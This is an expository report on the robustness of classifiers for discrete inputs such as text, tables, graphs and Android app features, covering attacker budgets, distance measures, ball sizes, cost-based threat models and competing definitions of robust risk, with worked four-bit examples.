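# Robust Classification of Discrete Inputs under a Distance Budget

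## Discrete inputs and an attacker with a budget

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. Many classifiers read inputs made of symbols from a finite set, such as the words of a message or the entries on a form. Research on the robustness of these classifiers examines how well their answers hold up when someone deliberately changes a few of the symbols. Robustness is only an interesting question if the changes are limited, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole input can obtain any answer the classifier ever gives.

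An input x is a string of n symbols. Each position is a feature, whose value is one of the q symbols in a finite alphabet, so there are qⁿ possible inputs. The classifier h is a function that gives every string a label, and the true labelling c gives every string its correct label. Most of the theory assumes that such a c exists. This is an idealisation, because some strings have no clear correct label, such as a string of random letters when the task is to label the opinion a text expresses.

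### Tables, texts and programs

A row in a table of categories is perhaps the simplest case. In census data, each row describes a person, and each categorical column holds a value from a fixed list, such as a list of occupations. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a census-income dataset and limits the attacker to changing zero, one or two categorical fields, with a separate limit for the numerical columns. The lists usually differ in length between columns. If q is the length of the longest list, the counts below become upper bounds.

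Software often stores a categorical field as a row of bits, one per category, with a single 1 marking the category that applies. An attack that treats those bits as ordinary numbers can produce impossible inputs. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) gives an example from network-traffic records that include a field for the state of the connection. Across 1,000 records, the entries for that field must add up to 1,000, one for each record, but attacks without constraints produced values as high as 247,739. No network connection has such a record, so we learn very little from how a detector classifies it.

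In a text, the features are characters or words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could replace words with synonyms, or a character with one next to it on an American keyboard. One of the paper's networks classified "you 've seen them a million times" as negative, but classified it as positive when "seen" was changed to "sern".

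A program can also be represented as a string of symbols, each recording whether the program has a particular feature, such as a request for camera access or a certain network address. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses 545,333 such features to describe each of 129,013 Android applications, so q = 2 and n = 545,333. The average application has only 48 of the features. Because the altered program must still run and do its damage, Grosse and colleagues let the attacker add features but never remove them, and only through the manifest, the file in which an application declares its components and permissions.

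### Error before any attack

A classifier is usually measured by its clean error, the share of unperturbed inputs it gets wrong. For inputs x drawn at random from a distribution D, this is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) treats clean error as the special case of error under attack in which the attacker may change nothing.

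Clean error is a poor guide to error under attack. With ordinary training, the character-level network of Huang and colleagues labelled 79.8% of unaltered test sentences correctly, but it stayed correct under every permitted combination of up to three typos on only 10.3%. A network they trained to withstand typos labelled 74.2% of unaltered sentences correctly and 73.1% under the same typo test.

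Many theorems require the distribution D to be a product distribution, meaning that the features are statistically independent. The probability of a string is then the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The simplest example is n fair coin flips, where each of the 2ⁿ bit strings has probability 1/2ⁿ.

Real data seldom follow a product distribution. Some early work on spam filters used the naive Bayes assumption, under which words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. Even under this assumption, mail as a whole does not follow a product distribution. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and two words each occur in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. Each word then occurs in half of all messages, so if the words were independent, both would appear in 25% of messages. They actually appear together in 34%, because a message with one of the words is probably spam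 and so probably has the other. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that results for such simple distributions do not cover images, voices or other data of practical interest, and offer theirs as a first step.

### What the attacker may do

A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns. A test-time attack, or evasion, alters the inputs that the finished classifier has to label. This report covers only test-time attacks and assumes that the training examples are uncorrupted. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that poisoning targets the learning algorithm, whereas evasion searches around one input to a fixed classifier, and that a defence against one need not help against the other. For example, training that hardens a classifier against altered inputs may not help reveal a backdoor planted in its training set.

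A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows when choosing the change. *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), distinguishes several levels of knowledge. The strongest attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its trained parameters, while the weakest can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Even the weakest attacker must have some idea of which features the classifier uses. For example, inserting code that never runs achieves nothing against a detector that only monitors a program's behaviour. Most of the theory assumes full knowledge because that gives the worst case. Knowledge of the input also matters, since an attacker who must fix one change in advance for all inputs is weaker than one who sees each input first.

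The usual measure of how far apart two strings are is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs of equal length differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. The distance does not depend on which symbol replaced which. The budget, k, is the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input. The ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance k of x, including x itself. The ball around 000 with a budget of 1 consists of 000, 100, 010 and 001.

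Some distance measures common for images work poorly for bits. One records only the largest change to any single pixel. Grosse and colleagues observed that a yes/no feature always changes by exactly 1, so this measure gives the same value whether one feature is altered or a thousand. They instead limited the number of altered features to 20.

Two inputs in the same ball need not mean the same thing. Changing one word, a Hamming distance of 1, can turn praise into condemnation. Zhao notes that for images, too, the ball is a threat model and not a complete theory of similarity, but that it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible. Researchers often narrow the threat model further, as with the synonyms and added features above. A guarantee for the whole ball still covers the narrower attacker, but an attack found in the ball may be one that this attacker cannot carry out.

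### The size of the ball

How many inputs can the attacker reach? To change exactly i positions, the attacker first picks the positions, which allows C(n,i) choices, the number of ways to select i things out of n. Each chosen position then takes one of the q − 1 other symbols. That gives C(n,i)(q−1)^i inputs at distance exactly i, and the ball contains all distances from 0 to k:

N = C(n,0) + C(n,1)(q−1) + C(n,2)(q−1)² + … + C(n,k)(q−1)^k

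Here N is the number of allowed perturbations, including no change, and is the same for every input x. For 100 bits and at most three changes, N = 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. For 100 positions over an alphabet of 20 symbols, each changed position can take 19 other values, so the terms for one, two and three changes are multiplied by 19, 19² = 361 and 19³ = 6,859. This gives N = 1 + 1,900 + 1,786,950 + 1,109,100,300 = 1,110,889,151.

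| Budget k | 100 bits | 100 positions, 20 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,901 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 1,788,851 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 1,110,889,151 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 512,128,852,376 |

The formula also matches counts from experiments. The sentence about the million times has 26 letters, and Huang and colleagues allowed their attacker one possible typo for each letter. Up to three typos therefore give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered sentences, the number they report.

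### Every worst case exists, but finding it is expensive

Because the ball is finite, it always contains a worst input, which one can find by trying every input in it. With real numbers, a worst input may not exist. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" to every number above 0.5, and we start from 0.3. Any increase of more than 0.2 changes the answer, so there is no smallest increase that does. For strings, the number of changes is a whole number, so if any changes alter the answer, there is a smallest number that does, and some string attains it.

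Enumeration can therefore settle, in principle, whether an attack exists. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) stress this advantage of finite input spaces over real-valued ones, where checking a whole ball would mean checking infinitely many points. They add that if an attack succeeds only when the classifier is wrong about the altered input, someone must also supply the true label of every altered input, most of which no one has ever labelled.

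The time needed to check every input in the ball rises very quickly. For a fixed budget, N grows roughly as the k-th power of n(q−1). A computer that runs the classifier a million times a second would need about 19 minutes to check the ball of 1,110,889,151 inputs around a single x. Allowing a fourth change would raise this to six days, and a fifth to six years.

This growth limited Huang and colleagues to small budgets. Their largest character-level ball on the film reviews held 206 inputs for one typo, 21,116 for two and 1,436,026 for three, matching the formula for 205 characters with one alternative each. A fourth typo would have brought it to about 73 million, and they stopped at three. On longer news texts they stopped at two. Enumeration is infeasible for the Android applications, where 20 changes among 545,333 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁶ inputs. Restricting the attacker to additions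 in the manifest still leaves around 10⁸⁹.

The obvious substitute is to search only part of the ball, but this can miss many damaging changes. Huang and colleagues tested a character-level network trained on examples from HotFlip, a heuristic search for damaging substitutions. Its accuracy was 74.9% against HotFlip with three typos, but fell to 25.8% when they enumerated all the permitted typos. So for about half of the test sentences, there was a damaging change that the search had missed. With synonyms, which allowed far fewer combinations, the two accuracies were 76.8% and 74.6%.

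### From spam filters to images and back

Work on attackers of this kind began with discrete data. Biggio and Roli date the field's first seminal work to 2004, when the problem was spam, and reject the common belief that the field started with image recognition in 2014. Spammers had learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game in which every change to a feature has a cost, and the spammer disguises a message only if the total cost is below the gain from getting it through.

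Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and assumed an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. In one version, the features are yes/no and every change counts as 1, so the total is a Hamming distance. They set no budget and looked for the fewest changes that would get a spam message past the filter. An attack within budget k exists exactly when that minimum is k or less. Their filters used almost 290,000 features. Using a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the disguises they found changed a median of 23 words against one type of filter and 10 against the other.

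Research attention then shifted to images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". They treated pixels as real numbers between 0 and 1 and looked for the change of smallest Euclidean length that produced a chosen wrong label. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, whereas much fainter deliberate changes made the network mislabel the digits every time. Diochnos and colleagues suggest that the problem attracted so many researchers because the original and altered pictures look strikingly alike to the human eye.

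The methods that followed mostly relied on continuous inputs, which can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers returned to discrete data when they tried to apply those methods to security problems. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues succeeded with Android malware. By adding at most 20 features, they made roughly 60% to 80% of the malicious applications that their networks had detected evade those networks. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) adapted robust training methods from continuous inputs to yes/no features. In *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, a thesis on texts and graphs, Ebrahimi argues that the very large share of models that read discrete data deserve the same scrutiny as image classifiers.

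Theorists turned to bit strings at about the same time. Gourdeau and colleagues considered the Hamming distance the only meaningful measure in that setting. This is more doubtful for text, because people also insert and delete words, and the Hamming distance is defined only for strings of equal length.

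## Choosing the distance and the size of the budget

A Hamming budget gives every change the same weight. This makes the inputs in the ball easy to count, but the budget is a poor fit where people insert and delete symbols, or where some features are much harder to change than others. Other distances put different inputs in the ball, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the distance.

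### Insertions and deletions

Adding an "x" to the front of "abcdef" and dropping the final "f" gives "xabcde". All six positions now hold a different letter, so the Hamming distance is 6. The edit distance is 2, because it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Since a substitution is also an edit, the edit distance between two strings of equal length never exceeds their Hamming distance. For the same budget, the edit ball therefore contains the Hamming ball, along with strings of other lengths.

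The size of the edit ball varies with the input. For bit strings of length 4 and a budget of 1, every Hamming ball holds five strings. The edit ball around 0000 holds 12: the string itself, four substitutions, six insertions, and 000, the only string a deletion can produce. The edit ball around 0101 holds 15, because the four possible deletions give four different strings.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a study of certificates for edit distance, defines the distance for any chosen subset of insertion, deletion and substitution. The distance from one text to another may then differ from the distance in the other direction. If the attacker can only delete words, one edit turns "not good" into "good", but no number of edits turns "good" into "not good".

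The unit of editing also matters, since replacing "good" with "bad" is one edit if the symbols are words but three if they are letters. The length of the text matters too, because changing three words can reverse the meaning of a five-word review but hardly affect a long article. Even a budget set as a percentage of the length may not treat all texts alike. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues note that longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words before accuracy suffers.

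### Prices and protected features

The simplest way to make some features harder to change is to give each feature i a weight wᵢ. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) defines the weighted Hamming distance between x and z as the sum of wᵢ over the positions where x and z differ. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary Hamming distance. An attacker cannot change a feature whose weight exceeds the budget. Suppose a loan form has weights of 1 for the email provider, 2 for the telephone number and 5 for the employer. With a budget of 3, an attacker can change both the email provider and the telephone number, but not the employer.

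A single weight per feature still treats every change to that feature the same, whichever value replaces which. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each categorical feature a table with a cost for changing each value to each other value. The cost is infinite if the change is impossible, and the total cost is the sum over all features. For fraudulent payments, the paper sets the cost of a Yahoo address at $0.12, the price at an online shop. An address at earthlink.net costs $50, because getting one means buying internet service. New users can no longer get addresses at rr.com.

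A change and its reverse can have different costs. In a dataset of bank-account applications, moving from a paid email provider to a free one cost $0.10, and the reverse cost $10. The Android attackers of Grosse and colleagues could add features but not remove them, an extreme case in which every removal has infinite cost. An asymmetric cost is not strictly a distance, because a mathematical distance must be symmetric. It also means that N, the number of allowed perturbations, depends on the input. If an attacker may turn one 0 into a 1 but not the reverse, the ball around 000 holds four strings, while the ball around 111 holds only 111 itself.

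### Separate budgets for additions and deletions

A graph can be written as a string with one bit for each pair of nodes, where a 1 means the pair is joined by an edge. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the attacker one budget, r_a, for additions (0 to 1) and another, r_d, for deletions (1 to 0). For a string of 10 bits with two 1s, r_a = 1 and r_d = 2 allow (1 + 8) × (1 + 2 + 1) = 36 strings, while a single Hamming budget of 3 would allow 176.

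Separate budgets for added and removed edges are useful because most real graphs have very few edges. One of the paper's datasets has 2,810 nodes with about six edges each. Randomly flipping 1% of the entries in its table of node pairs would add about 79,000 edges, or 28 per node, while removing fewer than 200. A single budget for both hides this difference.

The two budgets can still describe an ordinary Hamming ball, because a Hamming budget of r covers exactly the inputs that lie in at least one of the r + 1 balls with r_a + r_d = r. A guarantee for all of those balls therefore also holds for the Hamming ball. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that many threat models for graphs also cap the changes at each node. Their own threat model has no such cap, which makes the attacker stronger because it can use the whole budget on a single node.

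### Distances between coded inputs

Neural networks take vectors of numbers as input, so the way discrete inputs are encoded affects what a budget allows. For bit strings, each position that differs adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the squared Euclidean distance, so the squared distance equals the Hamming distance. A budget of k changes therefore corresponds to a Euclidean radius of √k, and doubling the radius allows four times as many changes.

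One-hot coding represents a category as a row of bits with a single 1. With four categories a, b, c and d, moving from b to c turns (0,1,0,0) into (0,0,1,0), which flips two coordinates. Changing the category of k features flips 2k coordinates and gives a squared Euclidean distance of 2k. A limit of four flipped coordinates therefore allows two changes of category, and a limit of one allows none.

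Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, correct for this by halving the sum of the absolute differences. If the cheapest change costs $2, the move from b to c costs ½ × 2 × $2 = $2. The 2023 method of Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues needs no halving, because the old coordinate has a weight of zero and only the new one adds to the cost. One-hot coding also discards any order among the categories. If a table sorts ages into ten bands, moving up one band counts the same as moving up nine.

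Like the impossible network-traffic records, an altered vector can be close to the original and still represent no real input. For example, (0,½,½,0) lies between b and c but stands for no category. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) rules out such vectors and also looks for impossible combinations, such as a web page where all the links are empty but 20% of them lead to other sites. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) finds that even a minimal change to a table can break rules that experts expect the data to follow. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, enforcing validity added little to the running time of the attacks.

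### A cap on every input or on the average

So far the budget has been a cap on the change to each input. Some theory, notably on source identification (telling which random source produced a string), limits the average change per symbol instead. If the average is taken over the symbols of a single string, a limit of 1% on strings of 100 symbols is the same as a cap of k = 1 on every input. If it is also taken over random inputs, the attacker can leave some strings alone and change others by more than 1%.

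A limit on the average number of changes gives the attacker more power than a per-input cap of the same size. Suppose half of all inputs need one change to be misclassified and the other half need three. With a cap of one change per input, the attack succeeds on half of them. With an average of one change per input, the attacker can change every input in the first half, which uses 0.5 of the average. The remaining 0.5 is enough to make three changes to another sixth of all inputs, so the attack succeeds on two thirds.

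An attacker who makes at most k changes to every input also averages at most k, but one who is only held to an average of k can exceed k on some inputs. The average still limits how many inputs can be changed heavily. If it is one change per input, at most 10% of inputs can receive ten or more. An average budget suits a spammer with a fixed sum to spend on a campaign, while a cap on every input is more natural for someone submitting a single loan application.

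### Money as the budget

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that attackers of tabular classifiers care about what a change costs, not whether anyone would notice it. If a fraudster reports an iPhone instead of an Android phone, for example, it is unclear what it would mean for the change to be imperceptible, and the fraudster does not need it to be. Early spam research also measured changes by their cost, but most later researchers used mathematical distances instead.

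The paper's main experiment used about 600,000 financial transactions, some of them fraudulent. The attacker could change the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit, averaged over three kinds of model. Against one neural network, successful attacks made an average profit of $125.

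They then trained models on attacked examples, assuming the attacker had a particular budget. Attackers could profit only by spending more than that. When the defender greatly underestimated the budget, training for 10 when the attacker had 1,000, the attacker again made large profits.

A simpler defence is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so there was little reason to estimate a budget. Accuracy fell more on the transactions, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on home loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%, which is not far above guessing.

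The later study by Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues used detailed price tables. On the transactions, a standard model built from decision trees was 81.2% accurate without an attack and 53.9% accurate against an attacker with $10. With their defence, the figures were 79.3% and 78.5%. Under attack, a simpler tree model was 66.3% accurate with their defence and 11.1% accurate with one designed for an unpriced distance. The two defences also differ in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the prices. The study used the same prices for training and testing, so it does not show what happens if the prices are wrong.

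Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that prices set by hand for one domain do not carry over to another. Of the nine earlier attacks on tabular data that they compare, only one measures cost in money, while four count the changed features. They propose a measure that can be computed from the data. It caps the change to each ordered feature at a fixed share of that feature's range, one thirtieth in their experiments, and then keeps the number of changed features low. This works for any table, but categorical features are only counted, so a new email address again counts the same as a stolen credit card.

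Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso concede that defenders may find costs hard to estimate, but reply that a lower bound is enough. If real prices are at least as high as the estimates, every attack within the real budget is also within the estimated one. This is correct, but a very low estimate makes the ball larger and can greatly reduce accuracy. On the transactions, training against a $30 budget hurt the model so much that ignoring the three changeable features worked better. The objection seems strongest against money as a general benchmark, since a bank defending one system can at least look up what stolen cards and email accounts sell for.

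The sensible budget may also differ between inputs. A fraudster who wants a profit of $100 can spend up to $1,900 on a transaction worth $2,000, but only $100 on one worth $200. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso found that, on the home loans, attackers who set their spending this way made larger profits against one model trained with the same budget for every input than against the undefended model.

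### How large a budget

Measured robustness depends heavily on the budget. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models pretrained for use on many different tables, also tested ordinary tabular models. Changing the size of the budget drastically changed the ordinary models' accuracy under attack, but giving a gradient-based attack more steps changed it little. Accuracies measured under different budgets are therefore not comparable.

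One way to choose the size of the budget is to raise it until the attack's success rate stops climbing. *TabAttackBench* (2025) does this across models and datasets, then uses the most common value for each attack method, which was 0.3 for three methods and 1 for three others. This tests each method at its full strength, but the budgets have little to do with what a real attacker can afford, since a fraudster's funds do not depend on the choice of algorithm.

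With real prices, robustness tends to change in steps as the budget grows. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues saw accuracy on the transactions fall steeply for budgets under $1, level off, and fall again once the attacker could afford more expensive email addresses. The exact budget hardly matters where accuracy is level, but a small error in a price could matter a great deal near a step.

Once the budget is large enough, the ball of inputs within it includes some whose true label has changed, so a larger budget is not simply a stricter test. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows that for images, a radius large enough to include harmless blur can also include such inputs. Shrinking the radius to exclude them then excludes the blur too.

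### When the attacker's distance is unknown

Döttling and colleagues prove that if the designer does not know the distance when training the classifier, robustness can be impossible for a small model, even when the same task is easy with a known distance. They explain the idea with a task in which the label is a single bit. Each input consists of three copies of the label, each encrypted with its own key. The keys are so long that the model can store only one. Under each possible distance, the attacker can replace one of the copies but not the other two.

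If the designer knows which copies are safe, the model can store the key to one of them and always read the correct label. If the attacker instead chooses the distance after training, they can first find out which key the model holds by replacing one copy at a time and watching the answers. The attacker then picks the distance that leaves this copy unprotected and replaces the copy with an encryption of the wrong label. The model cannot read the other two copies, so it gives the wrong answer.

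A model with all three keys could withstand any single change by taking a majority vote. Being robust under all three distances is therefore the same as being robust within a Hamming budget of 1, but it takes three times the memory.

The full theorem uses n encrypted copies and keys of length ℓ. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, a model of size ℓ is robust if the designer knows the distance, and a model of size nℓ is robust under every distance in the class. An efficient attacker who chooses the distance after training can defeat every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than (n/2)ℓ. In an example from Döttling and colleagues, a model of size 10¹⁰ is enough for a known distance, but no model smaller than 2.5 × 10¹² is robust if the attacker chooses the distance after training. The limit on size is essential because a model that could store all its training data could be trained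 once the distance is known.

The task is artificial, and fraud detection or text classification may behave differently. But the theorem shows that a better training method cannot always make up for not knowing what the attacker may change.

By contrast, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that when the learner knows the allowed perturbations, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) says that a major drawback of this standard setting is that it fixes one type of perturbation, which a learner cannot realistically know.

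Several papers study learners with only partial information about the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) lets the learner interact with an attacker during training. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the learner knows a class of possible perturbation sets but not which one applies. It also shows that some tasks are learnable without this knowledge, but only if the classifier may decline to answer.

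*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a learner who sees the original input and its label after each prediction. If the attacker's rule comes from a known finite list, the bounds grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, which doubles when the list grows from a thousand candidates to a million. This does not contradict the theorem of Döttling and colleagues, because Ashkezari's learner has no memory limit and can adjust after every attack, while their classifier is fixed before the attacker chooses the distance.

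## What counts as a successful attack

Suppose a classifier labels the review "a good film" as positive, and an attacker changes "good" to "bad". If the classifier now labels the review negative, its prediction has changed and no longer matches the original text's correct label, but it is correct for the altered text. If it still labels the review positive, its prediction is unchanged but now wrong. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes counts as a successful attack, and the measured risk can change from 0 to 1 depending on the definition.

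### Three definitions

Let x be the original input and x' the altered one. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by what the new prediction h(x') must differ from for the attack to succeed: the true label of x', the true label of x, or the earlier prediction h(x). Each definition gives a robust risk, the probability that the ball around a random input x contains at least one successful x'.

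| Robust risk | The attack succeeds if | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region risk | h(x') ≠ c(x') | exact-in-the-ball risk, true label loss |
| Corrupted-instance risk | h(x') ≠ c(x) | constant-in-the-ball risk, corrupted-input risk, stability loss |
| Prediction-change risk | h(x') ≠ h(x) | |

The first kind of attack succeeds if any input within the budget of x is in the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In the second, the classifier receives a corrupted copy of x and has to recover the original's label. To resist every attack on x under the first definition, the classifier must correctly label every input in the ball, meaning every input within the budget. Under the second, it must give all of them the correct label of x. The "in the ball" names come from Gourdeau and colleagues.

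Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, use the terms "true label loss" and "stability loss". Despite its name, stability loss is not the same as prediction change, because a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball still incurs it. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions has led to claims that only seem contradictory.

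Because the ball includes x itself, an input the classifier already gets wrong counts as a successful attack under the first two definitions, even with a budget of 0. Prediction-change risk is 0 at that budget. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) treats the unaltered input as a separate case, because otherwise the risk under attack could be lower than the clean error.

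We can also measure how many changes an attack needs on average, without fixing a budget. Diochnos and colleagues define robustness as the expected distance from a random input x to the nearest x' that counts as a success. Each of the three definitions of success gives its own version. If no input anywhere counts as a success, the robustness is infinite. Otherwise it equals the sum of 1 − (risk at budget k) over k = 0, 1, 2, ..., so it summarises the risks at all budgets in one number.

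### An example with four bits

Suppose the input bits are uniformly random and the true label is c = x1 AND x2, but the classifier also requires two irrelevant features, so h = x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4. Only the first four bits matter, and their 16 patterns are equally likely. The classifier is wrong on 1100, 1101 and 1110, where the true label is 1 but h is 0, so the clean error is 3/16.

Now let the attacker flip at most one bit.

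- Prediction-change risk is 5/16. The inputs are 1111, where any flip among the four bits changes the answer to 0, and 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, each of which is one flip away from 1111.
- Corrupted-instance risk is 6/16. The inputs are 1100, 1101 and 1110, which are already wrong; 1111, where a flip gives 0 instead of the correct 1; and 0111 and 1011, whose true label is 0 but which a flip turns into 1111.
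- Error-region risk is 10/16. The inputs are the same three errors and the seven patterns one flip away from them: 1111, 0100, 0101, 0110, 1000, 1001 and 1010.

The definitions disagree even about individual inputs. Flipping the first bit of 0111 gives 1111 and changes the prediction from 0 to 1. The first two definitions in the list count this as a success, but the true label of 1111 is also 1, so the new prediction is correct. Flipping the first bit of 0100 gives 1100. The classifier predicts 0 for both, but the true label changes to 1, so only the error-region definition counts this as a success.

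| Budget | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 5/16 | 6/16 | 10/16 |
| 2 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 15/16 |
| 3 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected distance | 2.06 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

### Longer conjunctions

Both functions in the example are monotone conjunctions, or ANDs of unnegated variables. Diochnos and colleagues worked out how the three measures behave for any such pair on uniform bits. Suppose h and c share m variables, h wrongly includes w others, and h misses u variables of c. Their lengths are then |h| = m + w and |c| = m + u. The clean error is (2^w + 2^u − 2) / 2^(m+u+w), which gives 3/16 for m = 2, w = 2 and u = 0.

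Prediction-change robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). On average, half of the variables in h are 0, and the attacker must set all of those to 1 to change the prediction. The extra term comes from inputs where every variable in h is already 1, which need one flip. Corrupted-instance robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Both measures therefore grow with the length of the classifier's conjunction, whatever the ground truth is.

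Error-region robustness depends on the shorter of the two conjunctions, the hypothesis h and the truth c. If h = c, the robustness is infinite. Otherwise, it lies between s/16 and s + 1, where s is the smaller of |h| and |c|. The attacker can produce an error by satisfying the shorter conjunction while leaving some variable of the longer one at 0. If c has 20 variables and h has those and 80 more, this takes about 10 flips on average, while changing the prediction takes about 50.

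Find-S, one of the oldest learning algorithms, produces such classifiers. It starts with the conjunction of all variables and, for each example labelled 1, drops every variable that is 0 in that example. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with 100 variables and 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each of 30 lengths of the true conjunction. When the true conjunction had 20 or more variables, Find-S almost always returned the conjunction of all 100. A random input satisfies a conjunction of 20 variables about one time in a million, so the training set usually contained no example labelled 1 and Find-S dropped no variables.

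The resulting classifier outputs 0 for almost every input. Its clean error is tiny because the true function is also almost always 0. Its robustness was about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the number of variables in the true function, or 10 flips for a function of 20 variables. The larger figure mostly reflects how hard it is to make this classifier output 1, even when 1 is correct.

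The gap between the three measures depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues also tested the Swapping Algorithm, which adds, removes or exchanges variables step by step and never used more than eight at the accuracy they required. When the true conjunction had 20 or more variables, the learned conjunction h was always shorter, and the three measures almost coincided. When the true conjunction had at most eight variables, both algorithms found it exactly, so error-region robustness was infinite while the other two measures stayed finite.

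Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default, and they use it in their theorem that a budget proportional to √n can overturn any classifier with a fixed clean error on uniform bits. Gourdeau and colleagues also use it to study whether conjunctions can be learned robustly.

### When the perfect classifier fails

A parity function gives the label 1 if the number of 1s among certain chosen positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Flipping any one of these positions changes the true label. Suppose the classifier is perfect, so h = c. Flipping one of these positions then always makes its output differ from the original label, because its output matches the new label. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that its corrupted-instance risk is therefore 1 for every budget of at least 1 and every distribution. Its error-region risk is 0, because it classifies every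 input correctly.

A classifier that always answers 0 has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the target function. On uniform bits, it is right on half of the inputs and no attack can change its answer, so its risk is 1/2. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) proves that always answering 0 also has a lower risk than the target when the target is a monotone conjunction on uniform bits and the attacker can flip one bit.

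The four-bit example shows that this can completely reverse a ranking. With c = x1 AND x2 and one flip, the risks, in sixteenths, are as follows.

| Classifier | Clean error | Error-region | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Always 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

Clean error and error-region risk rank the classifiers in one order, and the other two measures reverse it. Training for low corrupted-instance risk would push a learner here towards the classifier that ignores its input. This problem gets worse as the budget grows. Gourdeau notes that once the ball contains every possible input, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the true labelling function has the lowest error-region risk.

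Error-region risk can be stricter than corrupted-instance risk, even for a good classifier. Suppose the data contain only 000 and 111, equally often, and the true label is 1 only for 111. A classifier that takes the majority of the three bits labels both inputs correctly. Flipping one bit of either input doesn't change its answer, so its corrupted-instance risk is 0. But an attacker can turn 111 into 110 by flipping one bit, and the classifier answers 1 on 110, whose true label is 0. Its error-region risk is therefore 1/2.

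### When the definitions agree

If the true label is constant in the ball, then c(x') = c(x) for every x' the attacker can reach. Comparing h(x') with either label gives the same result, so error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk are equal. If the classifier is also correct on the original input, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction-change risk equals them too. Diochnos and colleagues give these two conditions and stress that neither holds in general.

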